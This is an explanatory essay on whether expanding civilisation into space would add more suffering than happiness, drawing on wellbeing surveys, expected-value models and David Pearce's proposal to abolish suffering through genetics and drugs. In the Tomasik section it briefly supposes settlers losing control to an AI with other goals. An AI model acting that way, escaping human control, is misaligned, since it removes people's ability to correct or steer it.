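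For this reason, Bergman thinks the step from an enormous number to infinity matters less than it seems. Someone who believes that outweighing an hour of cluster headache takes more happy lives than anyone could write down has more in common with him than with someone who thinks one happy month would be enough. For the sample habitat, requiring 10,000 good lives to outweigh each terrible one already gives the same verdict as requiring infinitely many.

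## Estimating how much suffering an expanded civilisation would contain

The sample habitat's ratio of 500 units of happiness to each unit of suffering is invented. To judge real expansion, we need the expected ratio, which is average happiness divided by average suffering, with each average taken over all possible outcomes and weighted by their probability. People have tried to estimate it by extrapolating from lives today and by reasoning about what future people will want and be able to do. Both approaches are indirect because nobody has lived in a self-sustaining habitat.

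### How many people have lives worth living today

Most global evidence comes from the Gallup World Poll, in which people rate their lives on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best. Gallup counts people as "thriving" if they rate their current life 7 or higher and expect to rate it 8 or higher in five years, and as "suffering" if both ratings are 4 or lower. According to Gallup's *More People Globally Living Better Lives*, 33 per cent of adults in the median country were thriving in 2024, and the share suffering had fallen to 7 per cent from 12 per cent in 2014. Gallup's *Life Evaluation Index* gives a higher worldwide figure of 12 per cent suffering, probably because it gives populous countries more weight than a median does.

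A person whom Gallup counts as suffering may still have a life worth living. To estimate how many people have welfare below zero, we need to know which step of the ladder corresponds to zero. The Happier Lives Institute, which researches wellbeing, collected eight estimates of this neutral point, ranging from 0.56 to 6.05 with an average of 2.82. Much of the variation comes from the wording. When researchers asked 70 people in Ghana and Kenya at what point life becomes worse than dying, the answer was 0.56. When others asked 128 British people for the point between being satisfied and dissatisfied, it was 5.30. Both high and low neutral points have uncomfortable implications. If the neutral point is 5, it would be bad to extend the lives of a great many people who seem to want to go on living, and if it is 0, even a life of constant agony could not be bad.

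The estimated share of people below neutral depends heavily on the choice of neutral point. The Effective Altruism Forum post *global life satisfaction distribution* combined ladder scores from 142 countries for 2020 and assumed a neutral point of 0.949, which puts 6.37 per cent of people below neutral. It also quotes MacAskill's tentative figure of 10 per cent. The post gives the ladder score at each tenth of the world population, so we can roughly repeat the calculation for other neutral points. The last column below treats each ladder step as one unit of welfare.

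| Neutral point | Where it comes from | People below it | Happiness per unit of suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | The forum post's assumption | 6% | about 140 |
| 2.00 | A small unpublished British study | 15% | about 23 |
| 2.82 | The average of the eight estimates | 22% | about 9 |
| 5.30 | The balance between satisfied and dissatisfied | 51% | about 0.9 |

The ratio falls from 140 to less than 1 even though nobody's answer to the ladder question changes. In every row, far more than one person in 10,000 has a life not worth living.

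The ladder also cannot represent the very worst lives, such as those of the 100 miserable settlers, which are 20 times as far below neutral as a good life is above it. With neutral at 2.82, the lowest possible score is 2.82 steps below neutral and the highest is 7.18 steps above it. If one person in a hundred were as badly off as those settlers, compared with the average good life, the ratio of 9 to 1 would fall to just under 3 to 1.

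Surveys also miss many of the people most likely to be suffering, because those who are homeless, displaced by war or severely ill are less likely to take part (*Is There a Predominance of Suffering?*). *How to quantify global human suffering?* reports a pilot survey of 485 people in which even common conditions such as tinnitus and loneliness could cause suffering that people rated as extreme. Respondents almost certainly overstated how long much of their suffering lasted, but their recollections also captured extreme suffering that questions about the present moment may miss. Comparisons between countries are also uncertain, because researchers had not used current global data to establish whether answers to the usual questions are comparable (*Are international happiness rankings reliable?*, 2025).

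Other evidence suggests that most people's lives are worth living, but it is weak. Few people kill themselves, but many who find life unbearable may stay alive out of fear of dying or for their children's sake. People report positive emotions about twice as often as negative ones, according to Deseret News' *world is happier but not most western countries* (2026). This ratio doesn't account for how intense the emotions are, and it is well below the 6 to 1 ratio of good to bad experience imagined earlier for the fortunate settlers.

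### Whether growing richer has reduced suffering

Over the past decade, thriving has generally increased in poorer regions. It has risen steadily in Latin America, Eastern Europe and much of Asia, but has not changed in South Asia since 2007. If the share of people suffering in the median country kept falling as quickly as it did between 2014 and 2024, it would take about 120 years to reach one in 10,000.

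The richest countries are a reason to doubt that it will. Thriving has declined in North America, Western Europe, Australia and New Zealand. CommBox's summary of the *World Happiness Report 2026* lists 15 Western industrial countries where happiness has dropped significantly since 2005–2010 and four where it has risen significantly. Gallup found that the share of American adults who were thriving fell from 59.2 per cent in June 2021 to 48.0 per cent in late 2025. Among Americans under 30, the share is now 20 points below its 2010 high, according to *Life Ratings of Young Adults Down 20 Points Since 2010* (Witters, 2026). The *World Happiness Report 2026* attributes an important part of the problem among young people to heavy social media use, which hardly existed a generation ago.

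In 2024, people rated their lives more highly than a decade earlier, but worry, stress and sadness were also more common. Gallup's *Tracking the World's Emotional Health* reports that 39 per cent of adults that year had worried a lot the previous day, 37 per cent had felt stressed and 26 per cent had felt sad. Someone who thinks welfare consists of how life feels would therefore see less improvement than someone who thinks it consists of how people judge their lives.

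Development explains only part of countries' gains in thriving. Gallup found that these gains were much more strongly related to growing optimism about the economy, satisfaction with personal freedom and a belief that children were doing well than to increases in income, schooling and life expectancy. The influence could run both ways, since people whose lives are improving may become more optimistic. Many people in a rich habitat might still be unhappy if they felt trapped there or feared for their children.

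### Which sources of suffering technology could reduce

Gottlieb divides suffering by its source:

- cruelty, when people enjoy causing harm;
- ideology, when people cause harm because they believe it is right;
- nature, including earthquakes and tsunamis;
- convenience, when people want something good and the easiest way to get it makes others suffer.

Gottlieb bases the argument for a higher expected ratio on convenience. Few people buy factory-farmed meat because they want animals to suffer, so they should be happy to switch to cultured meat, grown from cells without an animal, once it is as good and as cheap. Space settlers would have an extra reason to develop it, because raising cows in a habitat is impractical. Gottlieb adds that this doesn't imply that settling space would reduce other forms of suffering.

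The argument works when a harmless substitute exists and costs no more than the harmful method. But technology can create new ways of causing suffering for convenience, as it did with factory farming. Suffering from natural causes seems easier to reduce. A habitat in open space has no earthquakes, and its doctors may be able to cure diseases that are untreatable now, although a failure of its air supply could be worse than any earthquake. It is less clear that wealth would reduce suffering caused by cruelty or ideology. A sadist with better tools can do more damage, and so can a government that sincerely believes some of its citizens deserve to suffer.

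### Brauner and Grosse-Holz's case for a good future

Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, begin by imagining that humanity settles space much as it is now, taking animals with it. Their model gives this future a positive value if each creature counts in proportion to its number of neurons, but a negative one if it counts in proportion to the square root of that number, which gives small animals more weight. They conclude that extrapolation cannot settle the question, and offer a more general argument with five premises:

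1. Future people will have much more powerful tools for getting what they want. This extrapolates from a long historical record, and it applies to harmful aims as well as good ones.
2. Many of their wishes will concern others. People today have such wishes, but competition might favour the selfish. Brauner and Grosse-Holz reply, following the AI researcher Paul Christiano, that competition favours patience. People who want to improve the distant future have a reason to gather resources and keep them.
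3. These wishes are more likely to resemble what we would want after careful reflection, or to be unrelated to it, than to be its opposite. There are so many possible aims that few would be exact opposites of ours. An AI that wanted only to make paperclips, for example, would have no particular wish to prevent happiness. This is a judgement about possible minds, and no survey could test it.
4. Powerful people will mostly live well, because they can look after themselves and gain by cooperating. History offers some support for this.
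5. Powerless beings may live well too. If people made conscious artificial minds as tools and didn't care about them, those minds could easily suffer. But people who set out to create happiness or misery would produce much more of it with the same resources than people who cause it by accident, and more of them would choose happiness.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz believe that good futures would contain more happiness than bad ones would contain suffering, because indifferent people would spend most of their resources on things that are neither good nor bad. Their argument therefore doesn't require most futures to be good. They conclude that expansion has positive expected value on most welfarist views, though not an overwhelming majority of them, and negative expected value on views that give suffering much more weight than happiness.

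Some figures they invented to illustrate a different point show how much depends on the weight given to suffering. They imagine equal chances that indifferent or good people control the future. On a view that also values happiness, these futures are worth −5 and 100, so the average is 47.5. On a suffering-focused view, the same futures are worth −100 and −10, so the average is −55.

### Objections to the argument from good intentions

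Critics doubt that future people would avoid causing suffering just because they shared our values. Most people today want life to continue and spread, so a civilisation that kept their values could multiply suffering without wanting any of it. Evolution may also have biased us towards thinking life is worth its pain, because a species that doubted this would have left fewer descendants. If so, our descendants might not correct the bias even through careful reflection. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that the harm from side effects can outweigh the intended benefits, and give war, slavery and factory farming as examples.

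The argument about patience has a similar weakness, because competition could select for people who care about the distant future without selecting for people who care about others' welfare. A dictator or a sadist who expected to live for thousands of years would also have good reason to plan ahead.

Another objection is that happiness may be harder to create than suffering. Suppose a good life needs friendship, knowledge, freedom and pleasure together. A civilisation that secured only some of these might produce little of value, while pain is bad on its own. Many futures that narrowly failed to be good would then contain a lot of suffering and little of value to offset it. This is a serious problem for people who think welfare has many necessary ingredients, but much less of one for hedonists, who think pleasure alone is enough.

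Brauner and Grosse-Holz also make what they call "wild guesses" about whether expansion could reduce suffering overall. They assume that future people will spend 40 times as many resources on goals we would endorse as on opposite ones, and that there is a 20 per cent chance that the universe already contains beings we should care about. If it does, 25 per cent of the well-meaning resources will go towards relieving their suffering. The calculation compares two shares of the total:

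- suffering created: 1/40 = 2.5 per cent;
- suffering relieved: 20% × 25% × 39/40 = about 5 per cent.

Expansion would then relieve about twice as much suffering as it deliberately created. But if the ratio of good to bad intentions were 10 to 1, which critics consider generous, it would create 10 per cent and relieve only 4.5 per cent. The break-even ratio is 21 to 1. Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume that the side effects of people's other activities cancel out, so if those tended to cause harm, the break-even ratio would be higher. We cannot measure whether the real ratio is nearer to 10 to 1 or 40 to 1.

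### Anthis's arguments for and against

The sociologist Jacy Reese Anthis, co-founder of the Sentience Institute, tried to weigh all the main considerations instead of defending one side. *The Future Might Not Be So Great* (2022) lists six arguments for a positive expected value, six for a negative one, and others that could point either way. Most of the opposing arguments draw on similar facts.

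| For a good future | For a bad future |
|---|---|
| People have reduced violence, disease and poverty | People have a long record of harming each other and animals |
| People mostly want good things, and technology helps them get them | People also want power, status and revenge |
| Evolution can favour altruism | Evolution tends to produce more suffering than happiness |
| Beings that can suffer may be able to protect themselves | Many of them may be powerless |
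| Cooperation benefits everyone involved | Threatening to cause suffering can be a way to get resources |
| Future people may discover moral truths and act on them | People with great wealth can still be very unhappy |

Some of these claims are about the past, so we can check them. Violence has declined by many measures, for instance, although Anthis notes that Americans' reported happiness has barely changed since 1972. It is harder to judge how well past trends predict the lives of beings unlike any that have existed. Progress in the treatment of humans did not prevent factory farming, and someone in 1921 who inferred from that progress that humans would cause less suffering in future would have been badly wrong.

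Anthis scored the strength of each argument and combined the scores by several methods. The total was highly negative around 30 per cent of the time, weakly negative 40 per cent, weakly positive 30 per cent and almost never highly positive. These percentages describe how often different ways of combining subjective scores gave each result, so they do not imply a 70 per cent chance that the future will be bad. Anthis advises treating all such estimates with great scepticism, but is confident enough to prefer improving the quality of the future to increasing its population.

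### Tomasik's case that settlement increases suffering

Gottlieb observes that expansion will almost inevitably increase total suffering, because it will create many more beings who can suffer. Expansion can reduce the total only if settlers relieve more suffering elsewhere than they create.

In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) estimates a probability of about 70 per cent that settling space would cause more suffering than it reduces. The estimate leaves out happiness, so someone who weighs suffering and happiness equally could accept it and still support expansion. The figure is a personal judgement based on comparing ways settlement could relieve suffering with ways it could spread it.

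The main hope for reducing suffering through expansion is that settlers might find and help suffering creatures on other planets. Tomasik replies that we have not found any, that most alien life would probably be no more sentient than bacteria or plants, and that many people would want to leave it alone. Settlers could also spread animals to lifeless planets or run computer simulations with conscious inhabitants. Life on a planet uses only a tiny fraction of its star's energy, so a civilisation that captured the rest could run vastly more minds than nature ever has. Total suffering would then rise unless it were extremely rare among those minds.

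The physical part of this argument is strong, since a star has far more energy than life on its planets uses. It is much less certain that anyone would use that energy to run minds that suffer, because that depends on whether computers can be conscious and what future people choose to do with them.

Tomasik also considers whether aliens would settle the same region if humans did not. Suppose that settlers with human values would cause 0.5 units of suffering and aliens would cause 1. Human settlement would then reduce expected suffering if the chance of aliens coming were above 50 per cent. But settlers with human values might lose control, perhaps to an AI with other goals. If there is a 50 per cent chance of this, and the result would be as bad as alien settlement, the expected suffering from human settlement rises to 0.75 units, so the chance of aliens coming would have to be above 75 per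 cent. Tomasik finds it hard to be that confident, but admits that other assumptions could reverse the result.

### Why a small chance of catastrophe matters so much

Even an unlikely suffering catastrophe can dominate the expected ratio. Suppose the thousand habitats will probably turn out as planned, with the usual 100 miserable people in each, but there is a small chance that a tyrannical government takes them all over and reduces the one billion inhabitants to a welfare level of −1,000. The catastrophe would contain 1,000 billion units of suffering, about 20 times the happiness in the planned outcome.

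| Chance of catastrophe | Expected happiness (billions) | Expected suffering (billions) | Expected ratio | Happiness minus suffering (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.995 | 0.100 | 500 to 1 | 49.895 |
| 0.1% | 49.945 | 1.100 | 45 to 1 | 48.845 |
| 1% | 49.495 | 10.099 | 4.9 to 1 | 39.396 |
| 5% | 47.495 | 50.095 | 0.95 to 1 | −2.600 |

With a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, for example, the expected suffering is 0.99 × 0.1 billion from the planned outcome plus 0.01 × 1,000 billion from the catastrophe, or about 10.1 billion. Almost all of it comes from the catastrophe, and the ratio is about a hundredth of what it would be without that risk.

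The usual mistake is to treat the most likely future as the expected one. In the last row, the habitats will probably be very good, with 500 units of happiness for each unit of suffering, and that prediction will be right 19 times out of 20. Yet on the total view, building them is a bad gamble, because the twentieth case is bad enough to outweigh the rest. Averaging the ratios of the two outcomes is a less obvious form of the same mistake. At a 1 per cent chance, it gives 0.99 × 500 + 0.01 × 0 = 495, when the ratio of expected happiness to expected suffering is 4.9.

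If suffering has a weight of 1, the habitats stop being worth building when the chance of catastrophe passes about 4.8 per cent. The limit falls to about 0.5 per cent at a weight of 10 and 0.04 per cent at a weight of 100. At that last weight, a risk of one in 2,000 is enough to rule out habitats that would be worth building if they were sure to go as planned. If the catastrophe involved a hundred times as many people as the planned habitats, the limit would be about one in 2,000 even at a weight of 1.

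Adding a 1 per cent chance that everyone would live at +1,000 would cancel the 1 per cent chance of catastrophe on the total view, making the expected value about 48.9 billion. Brauner and Grosse-Holz rely on very good futures like this when they argue that people will use more resources to create happiness on purpose than to create suffering. Their case is strongest for someone who gives happiness and suffering equal weight and thinks the best lives can be as far above zero as the worst are below it. Someone who rejects either assumption needs the very good futures to be much more likely than the very bad ones, and evidence from present lives cannot establish that.

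## Can suffering be removed from human lives?

Parfit expected later generations to prevent most human suffering. The British philosopher David Pearce expects them to end it altogether by changing human biology. If Pearce is right, the misery of the 100 people in each sample habitat is a temporary problem, and someone who opposes expansion because of it has a reason to delay building until suffering can be eliminated, rather than reject it permanently.

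### What Pearce proposes

Pearce calls his proposal the abolitionist project, echoing the campaign against slavery. He set it out in a 1995 book, *The Hedonistic Imperative*, and more briefly in the talks behind HedWeb's *The Abolitionist Project* (2007). He starts from the idea of a partly inherited set-point, the level of mood each person returns to after good and bad events. If the set-point limits how happy anyone can be for long, then wealth, good government and even a perfectly designed habitat would leave people almost as prone to despair and jealousy as their ancestors. In Philosophy Now's *The End of Suffering*, Pearce claims that people with today's genes would still suffer in a recreated Garden of Eden.

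Pearce discusses three ways to move the hedonic set-point. The crudest is wireheading, the stimulation of the brain's pleasure centres through implanted electrodes. The pleasure does not fade with repetition, but a person in constant bliss would stop responding to the world and have no interest in raising children. Better drugs could avoid this if the brain settled on its own ideal dose, as a smoker's does with nicotine, but everyone would have to take them from birth. Pearce therefore prefers genetic engineering, which he would use to give everyone the temperament of the small minority whom psychiatrists call hyperthymic. These people are exceptionally happy, yet their moods still rise and fall with events, and they tend to be energetic and productive.

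The plan keeps the signals that pain and sadness provide. Pearce wants people to be motivated by degrees of well-being, which he calls gradients of bliss. Life would still feel better or worse as things went well or badly, but even the low points would be pleasant. Suppose a settler's mood is usually +20, on a scale where zero is neutral, and a broken leg sends it to −20. After the change, the same injury might send it from +110 to +70. Both drops are 40 points, and Pearce thinks a brain needs only the difference to learn and react.

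Pearce wants to eliminate involuntary suffering. In a discussion on HedWeb, he wrote that biotechnology would let people choose their own upper and lower limits of well-being, so presumably anyone who wanted to suffer could. He expects hardly anyone to want to. In a post in HedWeb's *JANUARY* (2026), he stresses freedom of choice but predicts that talk of optional suffering will come to sound as fanciful as talk of optional migraines. Pearce is a negative utilitarian, but he insists that people with other moral views can support the project.

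In a restatement, Pearce (2026) reduces the case to three claims:

1. A signal that does not feel bad could in principle do every useful job that suffering does.
2. The mechanisms that produce suffering are accidents of evolution, and people can edit them because DNA encodes them.
3. People therefore can abolish suffering in all sentient life, and they ought to.

The other two claims are not enough to support claim 3. Even if a trait depends on DNA, there may be no safe way to edit that DNA, and nobody may know how to build a signal that is possible in principle. The restatement's timetable sets aside the years to 2035 for new drugs and embryo screening. Human embryos would be edited by 2060, once animals had lived with raised set-points for two or three generations, and other species would come after that.

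It is unclear how much of the restatement Pearce wrote himself. An exchange published by HedWeb (2026) shows that the AI model Claude wrote a companion manifesto on neuroscience, also on his site, in reply to a one-line request. According to the restatement, scientists in 2025 kept gene-edited animals with raised set-points and no significant impairment. This would be the best evidence yet for the project, but the restatement gives no reference, so the claim should not count as evidence until someone produces one.

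### People born unable to feel pain

The clearest support for claim 2 comes from SCN9A, a gene with the instructions for a sodium channel, a pore that pain-sensing nerve cells need to fire. Cox, Reimann and colleagues (2006), in *An SCN9A channelopathy causes congenital inability to experience pain*, studied six children from three families in northern Pakistan who had never felt pain anywhere. The children could feel touch, warmth, cold, tickling and pressure, and their intelligence was normal. Each family had a different mutation in the gene, which every affected child had inherited from both parents. Human kidney cells given the healthy gene carried an electrical current more than a hundred times the background level, while cells given any of the three mutated genes carried a current no greater than background.

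A fault in one gene can switch off pain, but it also does great harm. All six children had injured their lips or tongue by biting, and two had lost the front third of the tongue. Most had had broken bones or bone infections, which adults discovered only because a child was limping or not using an arm. The researchers had first heard of the condition through a ten-year-old boy who performed in the street, pushing knives through his arms and walking on burning coals. He died around his fourteenth birthday after jumping off a roof.

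Later cases are similar. *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain* (Cox, Sheynin and colleagues, 2010) describes three Bedouin girls from one family who had lost toes and the tips of their tongues and had pulled out their own teeth. It also describes a British girl who bit her fingers as a baby without distress. By the age of five she had learned to stop because adults had reasoned with her, but doctors had taken weeks to find a broken bone in her foot. Teaching can replace part of what pain does, but it is slow and cannot warn people of injuries they have not noticed.

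Pearce can answer that these children lack the signal altogether, while he would keep the signal and remove only its awfulness. Pain asymbolia, a rare condition caused by damage to certain parts of the brain, gives some idea of what that might be like. Patients can still recognise a stimulus as painful, but their emotional response to it is much weaker. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* counts about 30 reported cases. The first patient, whom Schilder and Stengel described in 1928, could tell sharp from dull all over the body but also self-mutilated, which suggests that a signal may have to be unpleasant to protect anyone. The evidence is weak, because the patient's brain injury also impaired language, and Pearce's people would have a working system of rewards in place of distress. But nobody has yet seen such a system work in a person who never feels bad.

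People who feel no pain can still suffer, although many hopes for a genetic cure assume that they do not. Wheeler, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Case Report*, described a woman of 37 with no working copy of SCN9A. Because she could not feel pain, she broke her pelvis, apparently while giving birth, and kept walking on it for two months. The fractures and bleeding damaged her nerves. Four months after the birth, she had constant buzzing and electric shocks in both legs, and a vice-like squeezing in her pelvis when she walked. A standard drug for nerve pain did not help, and the symptoms were still present six years later. She told her doctors that she "suffers" if she walks too far.

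The condition also does not remove loneliness, grief, fear or depression. If a habitat's doctors disabled SCN9A in everyone, a settler whose life was at −1,000 because of cancer pain might be much better off, but one who was there because of severe depression would be no better off and would also have to check for burns every evening.

### Jo Cameron

The person Pearce cites most often is Jo Cameron, a retired schoolteacher who seems to feel little pain or anxiety. Habib, Okorokov and colleagues (2019) reported her case without naming her in *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient*. At 66 she had a hand operation that is normally very painful. Even after the nerve block had worn off, she took nothing stronger than paracetamol and rated her pain at 0 out of 10. She often noticed burns only when she smelled her own flesh burning, and Scotch bonnet chillies gave her only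 a "pleasant glow". She scored zero on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression, and said she never panicked, even in a recent car accident.

Cameron carries two genetic changes close together on chromosome 1. One is a common variant of FAAH, a gene for an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a substance that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. The other is a deletion of about 8,000 DNA letters in a neighbouring gene, which the researchers named FAAH-OUT. Her blood contained 70 per cent more anandamide than the average of four other people. Her son, who has the deletion but not the FAAH variant, is partly insensitive to pain, while her mother and daughter, who don't have the deletion, feel pain normally.

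In *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity*, Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues (2023) tested whether the deletion affects FAAH. When they cut the same stretch of DNA out of one chromosome in human kidney cells, FAAH activity fell by about half. They traced the drop to chemical tags that silence FAAH when FAAH-OUT is not working, and to the loss of DNA that normally boosts FAAH.

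The family pattern, the blood tests and the cell experiments fit together well, so the explanation of Cameron's insensitivity to pain is convincing. The explanation of her mood is weaker, because many things besides the two variants could make one person cheerful, including other genes and a good life. The researchers also did not report her relatives' moods. Habib and colleagues recorded frequent memory lapses, such as forgetting words mid-sentence, and many scars on her arms and hands, although the 2026 restatement denies any functional impairment.

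Drug companies have tried for 20 years to imitate the effect by blocking the enzyme in adults. None of their drugs has reached the clinic, according to Mikaeili and colleagues. One failed to relieve knee arthritis pain. Another caused a lethal brain reaction in a trial, which researchers later attributed to the drug's effects on other targets. Cameron has had her variants since conception, so blocking one enzyme in a 60-year-old may not reproduce whatever a lifetime of altered chemistry has done to her nervous system.

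### A new painkiller from the same line of research

Work on sodium channels has had more success. Suzetrigine, which Vertex sells as Journavx, blocks Nav1.8, a relative of the SCN9A channel that also helps pain-sensing nerves fire. The FDA, the American drug regulator, approved it in January 2025 for moderate to severe short-term pain in adults. It was the first painkiller of its class.

Suzetrigine's approval rested on two trials in people recovering from a tummy tuck or bunion removal. Patients received suzetrigine, a placebo or a combination of the opioid hydrocodone and paracetamol, without knowing which. They rated their pain from 0 to 10 over 48 hours, and the researchers added up how far it had fallen, hour by hour. Dividing a drug's advantage over placebo in this total by 48 gives the average difference in points on the scale. The figures come from two reviews, *Suzetrigine* and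 *From ion channel biology to clinical practice*.

| | Tummy tuck | Bunion removal |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,118 | 1,073 |
| Summed advantage over placebo (95% interval) | 48.4 (33.6 to 63.1) | 29.3 (14.0 to 44.6) |
| Average advantage per hour, 0–10 scale | 1.0 point | 0.6 points |
| Median time to a fall of at least 2 points, suzetrigine | 119 minutes | 240 minutes |
| Median time to a fall of at least 2 points, placebo | 480 minutes | 480 minutes |

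Suzetrigine did not relieve pain better than the opioid combination in either trial. After bunion removal the opioid looked better, but *Clinical Efficacy and Safety Profile of Suzetrigine* reports that the difference was no longer significant once the analysis included the ibuprofen patients could take as a top-up. Neither trial seems to have been designed to show that the two were equally good. Patients on suzetrigine had less nausea and vomiting, and its main attraction is that it avoids some of the risks of opioids.

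The results for chronic pain are weaker. In a trial with 192 people who had nerve pain from diabetes, average pain fell by about 2.2 points over 12 weeks at every dose of suzetrigine, similar to the fall with an existing drug. In December 2024, Vertex reported that pain in a sciatica trial had fallen by 2.0 points on both suzetrigine and placebo.

Children without a working SCN9A gene feel no pain at all. Suzetrigine, the best drug so far to come out of research into how nerves signal pain, is an advance, but it lowers pain by an average of a point or less on a ten-point scale.

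### Inherited mood, adaptation and depression

Twin studies support Pearce's claim that temperament is partly inherited. In a 2015 meta-analysis, the psychologist Meike Bartels estimated that genes account for about 36 per cent of the differences in well-being between people. This figure, called heritability, describes differences within the populations studied. It does not limit how happy anyone can be, and it can change when circumstances change. Young Americans have become much less likely to thrive since 2010, and their genes cannot have changed in that time. Pearce is mainly concerned with everyday moods, which may shift less easily than people's judgements of their lives. Still, the fall is hard to reconcile with the idea that environments hardly matter.

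His claim about adaptation is weaker. Pearce wrote in 2007 that people left quadriplegic by an accident are typically no less happy six months later than they were before it. The 2026 restatement repeats the point for lottery winners and paraplegics. The usual source is a 1978 study by Philip Brickman and colleagues, who asked 22 lottery winners, 22 of their neighbours and 29 people paralysed in accidents to rate their happiness from 0 to 5. The winners averaged 4.00 and the neighbours 3.82. The paralysed people averaged 2.96, which is higher than one might expect but well below the neighbours' average. In 2007 Richard Lucas published a better test using surveys that questioned the same people every year. Among 679 Germans and 272 Britons who became disabled, life satisfaction fell by between 0.4 and 1.3 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical distance between a person and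 the average), and it recovered little afterwards.

If losing the use of one's legs permanently lowers happiness, preventing the accident avoids that lasting loss. This weakens the case that only biological changes can reduce suffering. Safe habitats with good medicine would remove some suffering that genetic changes would otherwise have to remove.

Pearce's pessimism about present methods has the most support in the case of severe depression. In STAR*D, a large American trial, 3,671 outpatients tried up to four treatments in turn. The investigators estimated in 2006 that about 67 per cent would recover if no one dropped out. In 2023, Ed Pigott and colleagues reanalysed the data under the trial's original rules and got 35 per cent. Even by the higher estimate, a third of patients would still be ill after four treatments.

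Doctors call depression treatment-resistant when at least two adequate courses of medication have failed. Esketamine, a nasal spray that the FDA approved for this group in 2019, works faster than older drugs. In one of its main trials, 52 per cent of patients who took it with a new antidepressant were free of serious symptoms after four weeks, against 31 per cent of those who took the antidepressant with a placebo spray. Such relief would be a remarkable improvement for someone at −1,000, but nearly half of the patients who took esketamine were still ill.

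### Why many small genetic effects are hard to edit

In 2026 Pearce suggested that changing "a dozen or so genes", among them SCN9A, FAAH and FAAH-OUT, could make unpleasant experience trivial. In the same passage of HedWeb he called the obstacles huge, including that many genes influence each trait, that each gene influences many traits, and that the effects depend on a person's environment.

Cameron's mutations have an unusually large effect. Ordinary differences in mood come from many variants with tiny effects. In 2016, Aysu Okbay and colleagues searched the genomes of 298,420 people and found only three variants reliably associated with well-being, each with an effect of less than 0.02 standard deviations. In 2025, an international consortium compared more than 600,000 people who had had major depression with over four million who had not, and found 697 variants associated with it.

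Suppose each useful edit raised a person's set-point by 0.017 standard deviations and the effects added up. Raising it by one standard deviation would take about 60 edits. If each edit had a 99 per cent chance of working without harm, the chance of all 60 doing so would be about 55 per cent (0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.55). Raising it by two standard deviations, enough to take an average person to roughly the happiest 2 per cent of the population, would take about 120 edits, and the chance would fall to 30 per cent.

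The assumption that effects add up is optimistic, because nobody has tested such combinations. Many of the variants that studies detect are also only near the DNA that causes the effect, so editing them would achieve nothing. Genes that affect pain also have other functions. People without a working SCN9A gene cannot smell, and the FAAH variant is associated with more nausea after opioids.

In June 2026, Nature's news service reported the first precise editing of human embryos by a method that rewrites single DNA letters, but said the technique was far from ready for clinical use. The 2026 restatement accepts that present methods cannot change dozens or hundreds of places in an embryo's DNA at once.

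Meanwhile it recommends that people who use IVF choose the embryo with the best genetic score for well-being, and calls the case for this overwhelming. But choosing the best of ten embryos would raise the child's expected well-being by only about a tenth of a standard deviation. The score that Okbay and colleagues built from all the variants they measured explained about 0.9 per cent of the variation in well-being between people. The score's variance is about half as large among embryos from the same parents, so their predicted well-being differs by around 0.07 standard deviations, and the best of ten typically beats the average by 1.5 times that.

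Neither screening nor editing embryos helps anyone already alive. Even if a habitat's founders had perfect methods for both, its first generation would still need other forms of care.

### The gap between possible and actual relief

Much suffering continues although doctors know how to relieve it. In 2018, a commission set up by the medical journal The Lancet introduced a measure called serious health-related suffering, which covers suffering from illness or injury that damages a person's physical, social or emotional functioning and that only medical care can relieve. In an updated estimate published in 2025, the commission found that nearly 73.5 million people experienced it in 2021, 74 per cent more than in 1990. It also found that about four-fifths of them lived in low- and middle-income countries. The total is about one person in 107 worldwide, compared with one in 10,000 in the sample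 habitat, but many of the 73.5 million will have had lives well above −1,000.

Morphine would relieve much of the pain, and it is cheap. The 2018 report found that the world distributed 298.5 tonnes of morphine and equivalent opioids a year, and low-income countries received 0.1 tonnes of it. India had about 4 per cent of what its patients needed. At the lowest prices then available, $145 million a year would have paid for all the missing medicine. The obstacles are mostly non-technical and include strict drug laws, fear of addiction, too few trained staff and the low profit on a generic drug. The fear has some basis, since over-prescription in rich countries, above all the United States, has contributed to an epidemic of addiction and deaths.

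In 2007 Pearce cited the spread of consumer technology in response to the worry that only the rich would benefit from genetic engineering. Radio took about 50 years to spread around the world and television 20, while mobile phones took far less. Morphine is a better comparison, because people buy phones for themselves, but a patient in severe pain depends on a doctor, a pharmacy and a government for treatment, as a child with a genetic condition would. Chemists isolated morphine more than two centuries ago, and it still does not reach most of the people dying in pain.

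The history of anaesthesia is more encouraging. Until the 1840s surgeons operated on people who were awake, and limited their pain mainly by working fast. In October 1846 the dentist William Morton gave ether to a patient in Boston, and within months surgeons in Europe were using it too. Today a patient with access to a trained anaesthetist can expect to feel nothing. However, a 2014 British and Irish audit found that about one patient in 19,000 reported having been aware under general anaesthetic, and some of them suffered badly. Access is a much larger problem. In 2015 another Lancet commission estimated that five billion people could not get safe and affordable surgery with anaesthesia.

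Anaesthesia shows that people can almost end a kind of suffering that earlier generations thought unavoidable. It was an unusually easy case, because surgery is brief, its timing is known and the patient loses nothing by being unconscious for a few hours. People cannot spend their lives unconscious, so a remedy for chronic pain or despair has to remove the suffering and leave the rest of the mind working.

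### Whether people need to suffer

Some of Pearce's critics doubt that a life without suffering would be good. One version of this objection is that pain protects people, which is supported by the injuries of children who feel no pain. Other versions concern empathy, grief, character and freedom.

People who have never felt physical pain still seem able to empathise with those who do. Nicolas Danziger and colleagues scanned the brains of people born unable to feel pain while showing them others being hurt. According to *Walking a fine line*, a review of empathy in doctors, the anterior insula and part of the cingulate cortex responded, as in other people. The participants also used additional areas at the front of the brain. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* raises the possibility that they work out what others feel by taking their perspective. However, they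 have presumably known fear and sadness, so the studies show only that one can sympathise with pain without having felt it. Studies of pain insensitivity cannot show whether someone who had never suffered in any way could understand a person in despair.

Grief is a harder case for Pearce. To many people, part of loving someone is being devastated when they die. A settler whose mood dropped from +110 to +70 when their spouse died might miss them and think of them every day, yet still feel good. Pearce would reply that the settler's preferences are intact, since people can feel better without changing how they rank what matters to them. On a value-based theory of suffering, though, the loss itself might still count as suffering, even while the settler felt good. If that seems absurd, that is a reason to think suffering must feel bad, in which case Pearce's reply works.

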